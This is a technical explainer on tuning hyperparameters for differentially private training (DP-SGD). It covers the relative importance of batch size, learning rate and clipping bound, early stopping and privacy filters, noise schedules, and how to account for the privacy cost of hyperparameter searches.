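Few people have the resources to tune the learning rate, clipping bound, batch size and number of epochs all at once, and published advice conflicts on where to start. Li and colleagues call batch size "one of the most important hyperparameters to set correctly". Morsbach and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by McMahan, Andrew and colleagues that recommends tuning batch size before the clipping bound or the noise multiplier. Tramèr and Boneh argue that batch size hardly matters if the learning rate is scaled with it. In the largest experiment on the question, a replication study by Morsbach and colleagues, batch size explained less than 2% of the variation in accuracy.

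### The replication study

Morsbach and colleagues condensed the claims of about a dozen earlier papers into six conjectures and tested them with a new experiment. Many of those claims came from experiments that changed one setting at a time, which cannot show whether the effect of one setting depends on another. Others came from automated searches, which mostly try promising values, so their records are a biased sample.

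The new experiment drew all four settings independently at random for every run. It covered six datasets, six architectures and three privacy budgets, all with δ = 10⁻⁵ and without pretraining on public data.

| Task | Datasets | Architectures | ε | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple images | CIFAR-10, SVHN | Small convolutional network, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 3, 5, 7.5 | 2,250 |
| Harder images | CIFAR-100, ImageNette | Small convolutional network, ResNet-18, DenseNet | 7.5 | 900 |
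| Text | NEWS, IMDB | RNN, LSTM | 7.5 | 672 |

The 3,822 combinations of settings covered batch sizes from 16 to the whole dataset, 25 to 500 epochs, and values from 0.00001 to 10 for both the learning rate η and the clipping bound C. The program set σ to meet the target ε.

### How analysis of variance assigns importance

Morsbach and colleagues compared the settings using functional analysis of variance, which splits the variation in accuracy into a share for each setting. They first fitted a large collection of decision trees to predict accuracy from the settings. For each value of one setting, the method averages the predicted accuracy over all values of the others. The variance of these averages, divided by the total variance, is that setting's share. The variation that two settings explain together, beyond what each explains alone, is their interaction.

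Six invented results show the calculation:

| | η too low | η about right | η too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small batch | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Large batch | 10% | 70% | 10% |

The averages for the three learning rates are 10%, 65% and 10%, and their variance is 98.8% of the total. The averages for the two batch sizes are 26.7% and 30%, so batch size accounts for only 0.4%. The interaction accounts for the remaining 0.8%. At the best learning rate, however, switching to the larger batch adds 10 percentage points.

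### Results

The learning rate and the clipping bound dominated in all three sets of tasks.

| Share of variance | Simple images | Harder images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 23.2% | 23.2% | 28.1% |
| Clipping bound C | 24.0% | 24.1% | 22.6% |
| Interaction of η and C | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| η and C in total | 58.8% | 60.0% | 60.2% |
| Batch size B | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Epochs E | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

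The average predicted accuracy peaked when either η or C was between 0.5 and 1, but setting both in that range would have been a poor choice. The best image runs paired a large value of one with a small value of the other, or used two medium values, as expected from the rule of keeping ηC constant. *DP-KFC* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 150-trial search on MNIST at ε = 2, where the good pairs of η and C form a narrow diagonal ridge.

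Batch size had a small and inconsistent effect. On a scale from 0 (worst accuracy) to 100 (best), it changed the average predicted accuracy by at most 4 points for images and 8 for text. On CIFAR-10, accuracy dropped sharply for batches below 10,000, but on SVHN it was highest in that range. Smaller batches helped the LSTM but made little difference to the RNN.

| Conjecture | Outcome |
|---|---|
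| Batch size is the most important setting | Not replicated |
| Larger batches increase accuracy | Not replicated |
| The effect of batch size depends on other settings | Not replicated |
| The number of epochs has a significant effect | Replicated for images only |
| The effect of C depends on η | Replicated |
| The effect of η depends on C | Replicated, though a constant ηC fitted text less well |

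The first conjecture is stronger than what Li and colleagues wrote, since they called batch size only one of the most important settings.

Morsbach and colleagues also found an interaction that they had not seen in earlier work. On simple images, short runs did better with high learning rates and long runs with low ones, which fits the rule of keeping ηT constant.

### Why batch size explained so little

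A setting's share of the variance depends on the range of values tried. The ranges for η and C span six orders of magnitude, so most runs had a poor combination of the two. Suppose a run does well only when ηC is between 0.3 and 3. About 11% of runs would meet that condition if the draws were uniform on a linear scale, and about 6% if they were uniform on a logarithmic scale, which gives each order of magnitude equal weight. In the other runs, a better batch size could do little to raise accuracy.

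Morsbach and colleagues write that they drew the values uniformly and don't mention a logarithmic scale. If they used a linear scale, 90% of the learning rates would be above 1. *DP-SGD Without Clipping* (2023) also searched over settings that span several orders of magnitude, but drew them on a logarithmic scale to cover the range fairly.

Drawing batch sizes uniformly leaves the small values almost untested. For CIFAR-10, only about 2% of draws would be below 1,000, which is two or three of the 125 runs for each combination of architecture and budget. The batch sizes people usually consider, from a few hundred to a few thousand, would make up less than a tenth of the runs.

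Most of the batches were also large enough that the cumulative noise σ√T hardly changes with batch size. The earlier estimate of where it levels off, B ≈ 3.5μ²N/E, gives about 1,700 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 7.5 and 260 epochs, the middle of the study's range. About 97% of batch sizes drawn uniformly would be larger. Even a batch containing the whole dataset would leave 260 steps. Theory also predicts a weak effect of batch size here, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments in which small batches did badly.

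Three features of the analysis may have lowered the share further:

- The prediction model received both the batch size and the sampling rate as inputs. Within one dataset these carry the same information, so the model may have attributed part of the effect to the sampling rate, which has no row in the published table of shares.
- Each set of tasks had a single model for all its datasets and architectures. Opposite effects, such as those on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, partly cancel in the average.
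- The model's mean error on runs held back for testing was 3.6 to 5.7 points on the 100-point scale, about as large as the batch-size effect it had to measure for images.

The strong results for η and C are much less exposed to these problems, because their effects reached 50 points.

### Importance overall and gain near the optimum

Even a perfect analysis of variance over the whole search space would not show a user what to tune next, because it combines the differences between failed and mediocre runs with those between good and better ones. *PED-ANOVA* (Watanabe, Bansal and Hutter, 2023) distinguishes global importance, measured over the whole search space, from local importance, measured only among the better settings.

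They showed the difference on a benchmark of about 41 million settings for non-private image classifiers. The width of the network accounted for 60% of the importance for reaching the top 10% of results, but only 9% for getting from there to the top 1%. Nearly all the settings in the top 10% already used the same width, so there was little left to gain from tuning it. The importance of data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images, rose from 4% to 28%.

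Similarly, in the replication study, the number of epochs explained only 2.6% of the variance for simple images, but raising it from 25 to about 300 increased the average predicted accuracy by roughly 15 percentage points. Someone who left it at 25 because it explained so little of the variance would have missed this gain.

The opposite mistake is to spend many trials on a setting that explains much of the variance but has a reliable default. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (van Rijn and Hutter, 2017) warns that its method flags a setting as important even if the same value works best on nearly every dataset. *Tunability* (Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl, 2018) therefore proposes measuring how much tuning a setting improves performance over its default. In DP-SGD, the clipping bound C is a likely example. It explains almost a quarter of the variance when it ranges from 0.00001 to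 10, but much of that disappears if C stays at 1 and only η varies.

Experiments that retune the learning rate for each batch size come closer to measuring the gain near the optimum. Rehn and colleagues tried eight to ten learning rates for every pair of batch size and clipping bound, and found that accuracy peaked at intermediate batch sizes. They report that a less thorough search can miss such effects because the learning rate masks them. However, most of their image runs lasted only eight epochs, fewer than any run in the replication study, so their largest batches had too few steps. Gaponov and colleagues also retuned the learning rate and found that the best batch size was 10 to 100 times larger with privacy than without it. A user who kept a non-private batch size would therefore lose accuracy even with the best learning rate for that size.

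These experiments suggest that a wrong learning rate does the most damage, and that batch size matters a lot in short runs or when the starting value is far too small. Batch size matters little in long runs with batches of several thousand. This explanation fits the published results, but nobody has tested it directly in a single experiment.

### An order of tuning

The first settings to fix are those that need no training runs. Ponomareva and colleagues advise choosing the privacy budget and the maximum number of epochs, then calculating the noise multiplier. The user can also choose a provisional batch size at this stage, using the procedure described earlier. The learning rate should then be the first setting tuned by experiment.

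The first training runs should sweep η at a fixed, small C. Until the sweep has found a good η, comparisons of other settings are not very informative, as the failed runs in the invented example show.

After that, the user can test other batch sizes or other values of C. For a short run, or one whose original batch size came from non-private training, batch size should come first. For a run of several hundred epochs with a batch size already in the thousands, tuning the batch size can wait.

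C needs separate tuning when privacy is tight, when classes are hard, and when fine-tuning updates every parameter. In the last case, a small default can fail badly. When Rehn and colleagues fine-tuned whole image models on SUN397, gradients were much longer than when they trained about 1% of the parameters, and the best values of C were roughly 40 to 75, far above the usual 0.1 or 1. Extra epochs come last, if there is computation to spare. The exception is training from scratch with only a few dozen epochs, where adding more may help more than tuning either B or C.

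For large models, even the sweep over η takes a lot of compute. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, tune η on a narrow version of the model and rescale it for each layer of the full one. Automatic clipping removes the need to tune C. The small model must have the same ratio of noise to signal as the large one, since no choice of η can correct a mismatch. In their analysis, this ratio grows with the square root of a hidden layer's width, so a model a quarter as wide needs twice the noise-batch ratio σ/B to match. Learning rates transferred this way matched or beat individually tuned ones on three types of network, including GPT-2. Practitioners still have to choose the large model's batch size beforehand.

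### An experiment that would settle the question

van Rijn and Hutter describe a suitable test. For each setting in turn, they fix it at up to ten values across its range, tune all the others by random search at each value, and average the best results. The lower the average, the more it costs to leave that setting untuned. In trial runs, fixing an important setting at one good default had made it look unimportant, which is why they use several values.

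For DP-SGD, the experiment could use eight batch sizes, doubling from 256 to 32,768, with 20 trials of η and C for each. Repeating this for 8, 50 and 300 epochs at ε = 1 and ε = 8 would take 960 runs per dataset and architecture. Covering four such pairs would take about as many runs as the original study. η should be tested the same way, over a range that a sensible user might try, with B and C retuned at each value. If the explanation above is right, the best accuracy will depend strongly on batch size at 8 epochs and only weakly at 300.

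A first step that needs less compute would be to reanalyse the existing 3,822 runs, using only the best tenth in each scenario. This could show whether η and C still matter most among good runs. It would reveal little about batch sizes below 1,000, because the study has few such runs.

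## Spreading the budget over the run and stopping early

A well-chosen learning rate η can bring a model to a given accuracy in fewer steps. This doesn't lower ε by itself, because the accountant's calculation depends on the number of steps taken, not on what the model learns from them. The user benefits only by ending the run sooner, which lowers ε, or by planning a shorter run with less noise at the same ε.

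### What a faster run can save

The approximate formula gives μ ≈ 0.41 for the earlier run with q = 0.01, σ = 1 and 1,000 steps. If a better learning rate lets the run reach the desired accuracy after 600 steps, stopping there lowers μ to 0.32. Planning for 600 steps from the start would instead have allowed a lower σ, about 0.86, with μ still at 0.41.

| Run | Steps | σ | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | Noise per unit of distance |
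|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 1 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Stopped early | 600 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.2 | 1.29 |
| Planned for 600 steps | 600 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 1.6 | 1.11 |

The last column divides the accumulated noise by the distance the model moves, assuming the gradients keep the same direction and length. For a given distance, 600 large steps add 29% more noise than 1,000 small ones, and lowering σ offsets only part of the increase. If the model learned faster only because η was higher, a full-length run with a lower η should therefore do slightly better at the same ε, but would need two-thirds more computation.

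At larger σ, adding noise to allow more steps has little effect on accuracy. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) compared noise multipliers from 1.5 to 3 on four datasets at a fixed budget, so runs with more noise took more steps. The noise multiplier had a relatively weak effect on accuracy.

More steps can also make a model worse. In an experiment at ε = 0.8 in *How Private is Your Attention?* (2025), test error fell until about 140 steps and then rose as the noise accumulated.

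A planned stop at 600 steps uses 0.32 of the 0.41 budget and leaves about 0.26. The remainder is larger than the difference between the two numbers because Gaussian privacy parameters combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which makes it √(0.41² − 0.32²). The user could use this to evaluate the model with private data. But someone who finds out only at step 600 that the model is ready can't reduce the noise in the steps already taken.

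### Deciding when to stop

Suppose a program computes the exact loss on private data after every epoch and stops once the loss falls below a threshold. One person's record may determine whether the loss is below the threshold at a given check. If the run stops at step 600 with the record but continues without it, the number of steps reveals whether the record was there. The noise in the gradients doesn't hide this, and post-processing doesn't cover the check because the check uses the private data again.

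Adding noise to the loss protects privacy only if the noise has the right scale. *DPrivBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models reason about differential privacy, includes a training algorithm that adds noise to its loss test in proportion to the clipping bound C. This scale is wrong because clipping limits the gradients but not the losses, and a single example's loss may have no upper limit. The gradient updates alone meet the stated privacy guarantee, but the whole algorithm does not.

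A stopping rule is safe if it uses only public validation data and outputs that DP-SGD has already made private, such as the current parameters, because stopping is then post-processing. If the user has budgeted for 1,000 steps, the ε of 1.6 remains valid if the run stops earlier.

Reporting the lower ε of a run that happened to stop at step 600 is less simple, because an ordinary (ε, δ) guarantee describes the whole procedure, including the possibility that it would have continued to step 1,000. A bound that depends on how the run turned out is a different kind of guarantee, called ex-post. *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity* (Räisä, Koskela and Honkela, 2025) proves that a version based on Rényi divergence allows early stopping and still holds after post-processing. The paper's conversion to ε is looser than the usual one, so the ex-post figure would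 probably be somewhat above 1.2. A careful report would give this figure alongside the 1.6 and label it as ex-post.

Räisä and colleagues also allow a check on private validation data if the check is itself private. Accuracy works better than loss here because one record among n can change it by only about 1/n. If the training and validation sets do not overlap, each record is in only one of them, so the total privacy budget used is the larger of the amounts used for training and validation, not their sum.

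They tested this by fine-tuning the last layer of a pretrained image model with DP-Adam, using 500 CIFAR-10 images for training and another 500 for validation. Training began with a run at ε = 1.5 and continued in stages until validation accuracy reached a threshold. The method worked with both public and private validation data. The noisy private check sometimes accepted a model whose validation accuracy was below the threshold, but the final test accuracies were similar. They did not count the privacy loss from tuning the settings beforehand.

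### Letting the noise respond to earlier outputs

The adaptive composition theorem from the first section lets each step depend on earlier outputs, as long as the step's own privacy parameters are fixed in advance. A program can therefore change η in response to the noisy gradients without using any extra privacy budget. Changing σ or the sampling rate q in response to them requires a stronger result, because each step's privacy parameters then depend on the random outputs of earlier steps.

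*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced two tools for this case. A filter stops the computation before it exceeds a budget set in advance, while an odometer keeps a running total that is valid at any time. An odometer has to give slightly looser bounds.

Filters cost little or nothing extra. The one in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) stops before

√(2 · ln(1/δ) · Σεₜ²) + ½ · Σεₜ²

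exceeds the target ε, where εₜ is the charge for step t. For 100 steps at ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives 5.8, the same as the advanced composition theorem gave for a fixed plan. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (2026) notes that adaptivity is free under Rényi-based definitions too.

Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026) proved in *f-Differential Privacy Filters* that, with accountants that track the full privacy-loss distribution, updating the calculation after each step and stopping when it reaches the budget can still exceed the budget. This can happen even with the subsampled Gaussian noise of DP-SGD.

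The problem arises when a program can continue in two ways, one that protects better against attackers who accept few false positives and another that protects better against attackers who accept many. If the program chooses between them based on an earlier output, the run can protect less at some false-positive rate than either fixed plan would. A program that adapts σ or q during training should therefore use a Rényi filter, even though its bound is looser. Tran and colleagues also derive an approximate Gaussian filter, but it underestimates the privacy loss at realistic sampling rates.

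### SwiftKey's batch size

The privacy budget ended training early for a next-word prediction model deployed in Microsoft's keyboard app, SwiftKey. In *Privacy-Preserving Transformers*, Abouelenin, Abdelrehim and colleagues (2025) describe training the model on general text and then fine-tuning it privately on what users had typed, with a target of ε = 14 at δ = 10⁻⁸. This is a weak guarantee, since e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million.

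Abouelenin and colleagues found that larger batches lowered the evaluation loss, but training reached the target ε after fewer updates and so stopped too early. Larger batches also made the gradients less noisy, which allowed a higher learning rate. The team settled on a batch of about 64,000 sentences and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and suggest that a larger batch might suit a larger dataset. One of their fine-tuning runs with these settings took 28,000 updates.

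The early stops imply that σ did not rise enough to offset the larger batches, so the comparison is biased towards smaller ones. A larger batch might have performed best if σ had been recalculated for the same number of epochs.

More data narrowed the gap between private and non-private training. On short typing samples, private training lowered the next-word prediction score by 0.74 points with about 280 million fine-tuning sentences, but by 0.10 points with about 628 million and a larger pretraining set. The lower sampling rate probably explains part of this improvement.

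### Comparing methods by the ε they need

*DPDR* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) compares training methods by the ε each needs to reach a given accuracy. Its own method reuses information from earlier steps. Early in training, successive gradients point in similar directions, so DP-SGD keeps spending budget on information that earlier steps already provided. DPDR splits each gradient into a part along the previous noisy gradient and a remainder, and spends most of the budget on the remainder. After the early steps, it switches to ordinary DP-SGD.

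On CIFAR-10, DPDR reached 55% accuracy at ε = 2.59, while DP-SGD and its variants needed an ε about 0.2 higher. Under the approximate formula, that difference corresponds to about 12% fewer steps for DPDR at δ = 10⁻⁵ and equal σ.

This saves privacy only for someone who stops at 55% accuracy. A user who continues training to ε = 3 gets a more accurate model instead, reaching 57.1% with DPDR and 55.5% with DP-SGD. The stopping point also has to be chosen using public data or a private check, or fixed in advance. If Liu and colleagues took the 2.59 from a run planned for ε = 3, the comparison is slightly unfair to both methods, because a run planned to end at 55% would have used a different σ.

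Comparing the methods' accuracies at the same final ε, with σ and η retuned for each, avoids these problems. Liu and colleagues report such results, although they leave out the privacy loss from tuning.

### When noise matters most

The runs so far used the same σ and batch size at every step. A schedule changes them during training, and the approximate formula becomes

μ² ≈ Σ qₜ² · (exp(1/σₜ²) − 1),

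where qₜ and σₜ are the values at step t. A step with given values costs the same at the start of the run as at the end.

The noise's effect on the finished model depends on when it is added. The learning rate scales the noise as it enters the parameters, and later steps can then shrink it. In the earlier one-parameter example, each step multiplies the noise already present by 1 − η. At η = 0.05, noise from the first of 100 steps shrinks to 0.6% of its original size by the end, while noise from the last step remains in full. Keeping the noise equally low at both steps therefore wastes some of the budget.

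Biccari and Song (2026), in *When to Spend Privacy*, treat this as an allocation problem. They fix the total privacy charge and look for the values of σₜ that minimize the expected squared distance between the final parameters and those of the same run without noise. The charge for step t is ρₜ = 1/(2σₜ²), as in the first section but with σₜ in units of 2C, and the total is the sum over all steps.

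If the training dynamics are approximately linear, the expected squared distance is

Σ aₜ/ρₜ,

where aₜ measures how strongly noise at step t affects the final model. It grows with the square of the learning rate and also depends on how later steps shrink or amplify the noise. Moving a little of the budget from one step to another reduces the total whenever aₜ/ρₜ² differs between them. At the optimum this ratio is the same everywhere, which gives the square-root law

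ρₜ = ρ · √aₜ / Σ√aₛ,

where ρ is the total charge and the sum runs over all steps. A step whose noise matters four times as much gets twice the charge, and its σ is lower by a factor of √2. If steps differ only in their learning rates, the charge should be proportional to η.

### Changing the learning rate instead

In the one-parameter example with η = 0.05, the square-root law reduces the final noise variance from 0.026 to 0.010 for the same total charge. A learning-rate schedule can also reach 0.010 with constant noise if η is 1 at the first step, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on. The first step moves the parameter to the minimum, and the remaining steps average out the noise. The noise at each step then contributes equally to the final variance, so changing σ as well brings no further gain.

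Such a large first step would rarely work for a neural network, but a less extreme version can help. Abadi and colleagues found a small benefit from starting with a relatively high learning rate, lowering it linearly over a few epochs and then keeping it constant. Non-private training often reduces the learning rate to a very small value, but they never needed to do this.

Biccari and Song's experiments also show how much of the gain comes from the learning rate. They compared their optimised schedules with constant noise and with a simple rule that sets each step's share of the privacy budget in proportion to η. The table shows how much each reduced the squared distance from the noiseless model, relative to constant noise.

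| Task | Learning rate | Optimised schedule | Charge proportional to η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on generated data | Constant | 1.0–1.8% | None |
| Clothing-image classifier, trained from scratch | Constant | Less than 0.02% either way | None |
| Clothing-image classifier, pretrained | Raised partway through | 27.45% | 27.47% |
| Final part of a clothing-image classifier | Constant | 4.3–7.7% | None |

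When the learning rate rose partway through training, the simple rule did as well as the full optimisation. With a constant learning rate, the simple rule is the same as constant noise, and the optimised schedule gained 0% to 8%. In the last task, the optimised schedule's average advantage over a schedule based on the linear approximation was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

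Parameters closer to the noiseless ones also gave slightly better predictions. In the task with the rising learning rate, test accuracy at the smallest budget rose from 68.6% with constant noise to 69.4% with the optimised schedule. Allocating the privacy budget to steps in proportion to the learning rate η gave nearly the same accuracy. This simple rule is therefore enough for most users if the learning rate changes, and constant noise is reasonable if the rate is fixed.

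*Dyn-D²P* (2025) reports a larger gain for training spread across several machines without a central server. At ε = 0.3, changing the noise during training gave 39% higher accuracy than constant noise, and the advantage was smaller at larger ε. The one-parameter example suggests testing whether such a gain remains when the constant-noise run uses a tuned learning-rate schedule.

Biccari and Song's calculation leaves out amplification by subsampling, which matters when σ is small. In their calculation, halving σ always multiplies the privacy budget a step uses by four. With amplification, halving σ from 2 to 1 multiplies a step's contribution to μ² by about 6, and halving it from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 31. A schedule that concentrates the budget on a few steps could therefore use much more of it than the square-root law assumes. Before using such a schedule in DP-SGD, the user should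 compute its ε with an accountant that accepts a different σ for each step.

### Changing the batch size or correlating the noise

The batch size can also change during a run. In *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT*, Anil and colleagues noticed that gradients shrink as training progresses, so the noise becomes larger relative to the signal. They raised the batch size from 262,144 to 1,048,576 over the first 7,500 steps. The model matched the accuracy of one trained with the largest batch throughout and processed 14% fewer examples.

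The schedule could also reduce the privacy loss. At the same σ, a step with the smallest batch adds a sixteenth as much to μ² as a step with the largest. A linear increase in batch size during a 20,000-step run would account for the 14% saving and would also lower μ by about 11%.

Another approach correlates the noise across steps so that some of it cancels out later. Earlier theory mostly assumed a constant learning rate. *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training* (Kalinin, 2025) designs the correlations for a given learning-rate schedule, which improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on IMDB film reviews. Correlated noise needs its own privacy analysis because the standard DP-SGD accountant assumes independent noise at every step.

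### When choosing a schedule is free

Choosing a schedule uses none of the privacy budget if the choice depends only on information independent of the private dataset, such as public or synthetic data. Biccari and Song prove this for schedules fixed before training. In their experiments, they designed each schedule on public records and then trained on separate private ones. In the task with the rising learning rate, the gain remained when they altered the public sample and recomputed the schedule, but they did not test large differences between public and private data.

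If the private data influence the schedule, the selection must be differentially private, and the privacy budget it uses adds to the budget used in training. Trying five schedules on the private data and keeping the most accurate one does not meet this condition, even if each run stays within its own budget.

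## Paying for the hyperparameter search

Trying several learning rates or batch sizes on private data and keeping the best model uses more of the privacy budget than the chosen run alone. The ε for that run is calculated by comparing training with and without one record at the same settings. But removing a record could also change which settings are chosen, and the calculation doesn't include that effect.

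In *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy*, Papernot and Steinke (2021) trained a simple classifier without privacy on a constructed dataset of 40 points and tuned the penalty for misclassified points. Raising the penalty lowered accuracy, but after they added eight outliers, the best penalty was around 8. Anyone who saw the chosen penalty could therefore tell whether the outliers were in the data, even if the final run at that setting was private.

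Many papers do not count the privacy loss from the hyperparameter search. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, call this standard practice and explain that it usually assumes a few settings carry too little information to matter. That assumption is plausible for a single learning rate, but it is not a guarantee. Wang and colleagues, for example, report an ε of 2 that covers only the final model. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *A New Linear Scaling Rule for Private Adaptive Hyperparameter Optimization*, list several papers whose privacy accounting leaves out many trials, including the paper by De and colleagues on image classifiers.

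### Adding up every run

The simplest way to account for the search is to compose the privacy losses of all the runs. If each run has Gaussian privacy parameter μ, then k runs together have parameter μ√k. This accounting covers searches in which later trials depend on earlier results, such as a sweep that extends its range when the best value is at the edge. It also allows the user to release every model.

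Trying five learning rates at each of the three batch sizes in the earlier procedure for choosing a batch size takes 15 runs. If each run has μ = 0.41, or ε = 1.6, the whole search has ε ≈ 7.7. Keeping the total ε at 1.6 would require σ ≈ 3.0 in every run instead of 1.

Releasing only the best model does not generally reduce the privacy loss if the number of runs is fixed. Suppose a run with ε = 0.1 ends below 80% accuracy with probability 0.5 when a record is absent and 0.452 when it is present. The ratio of these probabilities is about e^0.1, or 1.1. The best of ten runs is below 80% only if all ten are, so the ratio becomes about e^1, or 2.7. Papernot and Steinke prove that, in the worst case, releasing the best of m runs has m times the ε of a single run.

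### Choosing among a random number of runs

Papernot and Steinke avoid this by making the number of runs random:

1. Fix a list of candidate settings and a probability distribution for the number of runs, K.
2. Draw K, and for each run pick a setting from the list at random and train with DP-SGD.
3. Release only the best model and its settings.

An attacker who sees a poor result then can't tell whether many runs all failed or only a few took place. In the example above, drawing K from a logarithmic distribution with mean 10 lowers the ratio from 2.7 to 1.15.

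If each run satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0, the released model has at most 2ε with a logarithmic distribution, whatever the mean. Earlier work by Liu and Talwar gave 3ε with a geometric one. DP-SGD needs a positive δ, so Papernot and Steinke derived bounds based on Rényi divergence. For a run that behaves like one Gaussian release with ρ = μ²/2, the bound with a logarithmic distribution is

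ρ(λ − 1) + log(m)/(λ − 1) + 2√(ρ · log(1/γ)).

Here λ is the order of the divergence, m is the mean number of runs, and γ is a parameter of the distribution that satisfies m = (1/γ − 1)/log(1/γ). This form applies only when λ is large enough. Without tuning, the bound is ρλ. The bound depends on m only through logarithms, so a much longer search adds little to it.

The table applies these bounds to runs with μ = 0.41, each treated as one Gaussian release. It also includes the Poisson distribution, for which Papernot and Steinke prove a separate bound. All values are ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

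| Number of runs (fixed or mean) | Fixed number, all counted | Logarithmic | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 30 | 11.7 | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 25.6 | 3.6 | 11.6 |

With ten runs on average, ε roughly doubles from the single run's 1.6, consistent with Papernot and Steinke's warning that accounting for tuning may double or triple ε.

The logarithmic distribution gives the lowest ε for long searches, but the number of runs varies widely. A search consists of a single run 27% of the time when the mean is 10, and still 15% of the time when the mean is 100. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that such a search has a decent chance of giving poor results. With the Poisson distribution, the number of runs stays much closer to its mean. This distribution gave the best trade-off between accuracy and privacy when Papernot and Steinke tuned the learning rate of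 an MNIST classifier, an easy task that needs few trials.

Random picks can also miss the best setting. If there are ten candidates and the number of runs is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 10, a given candidate has a 37% chance of never being tried. A geometric distribution would need a mean of 891 runs to lower that chance to 1%. *Adapting to Linear Separable Subsets with Large-Margin in Differentially Private Learning* (2025) compares random selection with an iterative search in theory, for a list of about log n candidates and n records. The iterative search needs on the order of log n runs, while random selection needs about n² log n for a similar accuracy bound. For a short list, it is often better to try each candidate once and count every run toward the privacy budget.

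The method also requires the user to fix the list of candidates in advance, so it doesn't cover adaptive searches. The same Rényi bound must hold for every candidate, which is automatic when only η or C varies. Batch sizes with the same (ε, δ) can have different Rényi curves, so when the batch size varies, the calculation must use the largest value at each order.

### Tuning on part of the data

In *Practical Differentially Private Hyperparameter Tuning with Subsampling*, Koskela and Kulkarni (2023) tune on a random tenth of the records to reduce both privacy loss and computation. They then train the final model on the remaining records or on the full dataset. They keep C, σ, the sampling rate and the number of steps the same, so a dataset ten times as large has batches ten times as large. With DP-SGD, they also multiply η by ten, which leaves the total noise in the parameters unchanged.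 With DP-Adam, keeping η fixed worked better, which is consistent with the earlier scaling rule for a fixed number of steps.

The privacy saving comes from amplification by subsampling, because each record has only a 10% chance of being used in the search. In the example above, a logarithmic search with a mean of ten runs has ε = 3.0 for the records in the subset. The general amplification formula reduces this to about 1.1 for the whole dataset. Adding 1.6 for the final run gives 2.7, at a slightly larger δ. Tuning on the full data gives 3.0, so the privacy saving here is small, but the computation falls by a factor of five.

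Koskela and Kulkarni tuned the learning rate on CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and IMDB film reviews, drawing the number of runs from a Poisson distribution with mean 15. Their method needed about a sixth as many gradient computations as tuning on the full data and gave better accuracy for the same total ε. They treated the test data used to compare candidates as public, so private test data would need its own protection.

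The best settings for a subset may not suit the full dataset. Panda and colleagues tried tuning on half of ImageNet and found no procedure by which performance on the half reliably predicted performance on the whole. When they compared ways to reduce the privacy budget used by each trial, subsampling gave 41.3% accuracy and adding noise gave 84.1%, against a reference of 87%.

### Extrapolating from small budgets

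Panda and colleagues therefore run their trials on all the data, but with much more noise than the final run. They combine the learning rate and the number of steps into one quantity, the total step size r = ηT, and fix the other settings, including full-dataset batches and C = 1. The search has four stages:

1. Train three models at a very small ε, each with a different r, and keep the best r.
2. Do the same at a slightly larger ε.
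3. Draw a straight line through the two best values of r and extend it to the ε of the final run.
4. Choose η and T whose product is close to the predicted r, and train the final model.

This agrees with Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues' rule that the best ηT grows in proportion to the privacy budget. Fitting a line to data is more flexible because the line need not pass through zero.

The search uses little of the budget, because a trial with a tenth of the final run's μ adds a hundredth as much to the total μ² as the final run does. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with a pretrained model and a total ε of 1, three trials at ε = 0.1 and three at ε = 0.2 left ε = 0.88 for the final run. That run reached 98.81% accuracy, compared with 99.00% for a run that used the whole budget with settings already known.

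The gap was larger on harder tasks. In the table, "one random setting" means a single run with the full budget and randomly chosen settings. The grid search results don't count the privacy budget used by the search, so they show roughly the best achievable accuracy. The SQuAD row is for a 13-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on 1,000 question-answering examples.

| Dataset | One random setting | Linear scaling | Grid search, cost not counted |
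|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no public data | 44.0 | 62.6 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 84.4 | 89.1 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet | 81.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 |
| SQuAD | 49.3 | 78.1 | 82.4 |

The method closed between 74% and 87% of the gap. It took seven runs instead of about 100, or seven GPU hours if each run takes an hour on one GPU. Its three stages of training have to run one after another, so the method takes three hours even with many GPUs, while a grid search could run all its trials at once.

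In Koskela and Kulkarni's CIFAR-10 setting, linear scaling reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 67% for their method and 66% for Papernot and Steinke's. Part of this gain came from a tighter accountant that the other two methods cannot use.

The method fails when the total ε is small and the task is hard, because models trained with a fraction of the budget learn too little for their results to rank the settings. It also depends on good defaults for every hyperparameter except η and T. On CIFAR-100, also searching over the batch size and clipping bound gave worse results than leaving them fixed.

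### Saving computation with smaller batches

Sander and colleagues address a different problem: large private runs take too much computation to repeat. Their method, TAN (total amount of noise), scales σ and B together and keeps the number of steps fixed. This keeps the noise in the averaged gradient the same, so a small-batch run should behave much like the large one.

For ImageNet, they tuned with batches of 128 to predict the best settings for batches of 16,384, which cut the computation of each trial by a factor of 128. The best learning rate was the same for every batch size from 128 to 1,024, as expected when the number of steps is fixed. They also used small batches to compare training lengths, and found that doubling the batch size and taking a quarter as many steps did better. The final run used batches of 32,768 and reached 39.2% accuracy at ε = 8 when trained from scratch, compared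 with the 32.4% that De and colleagues had reported.

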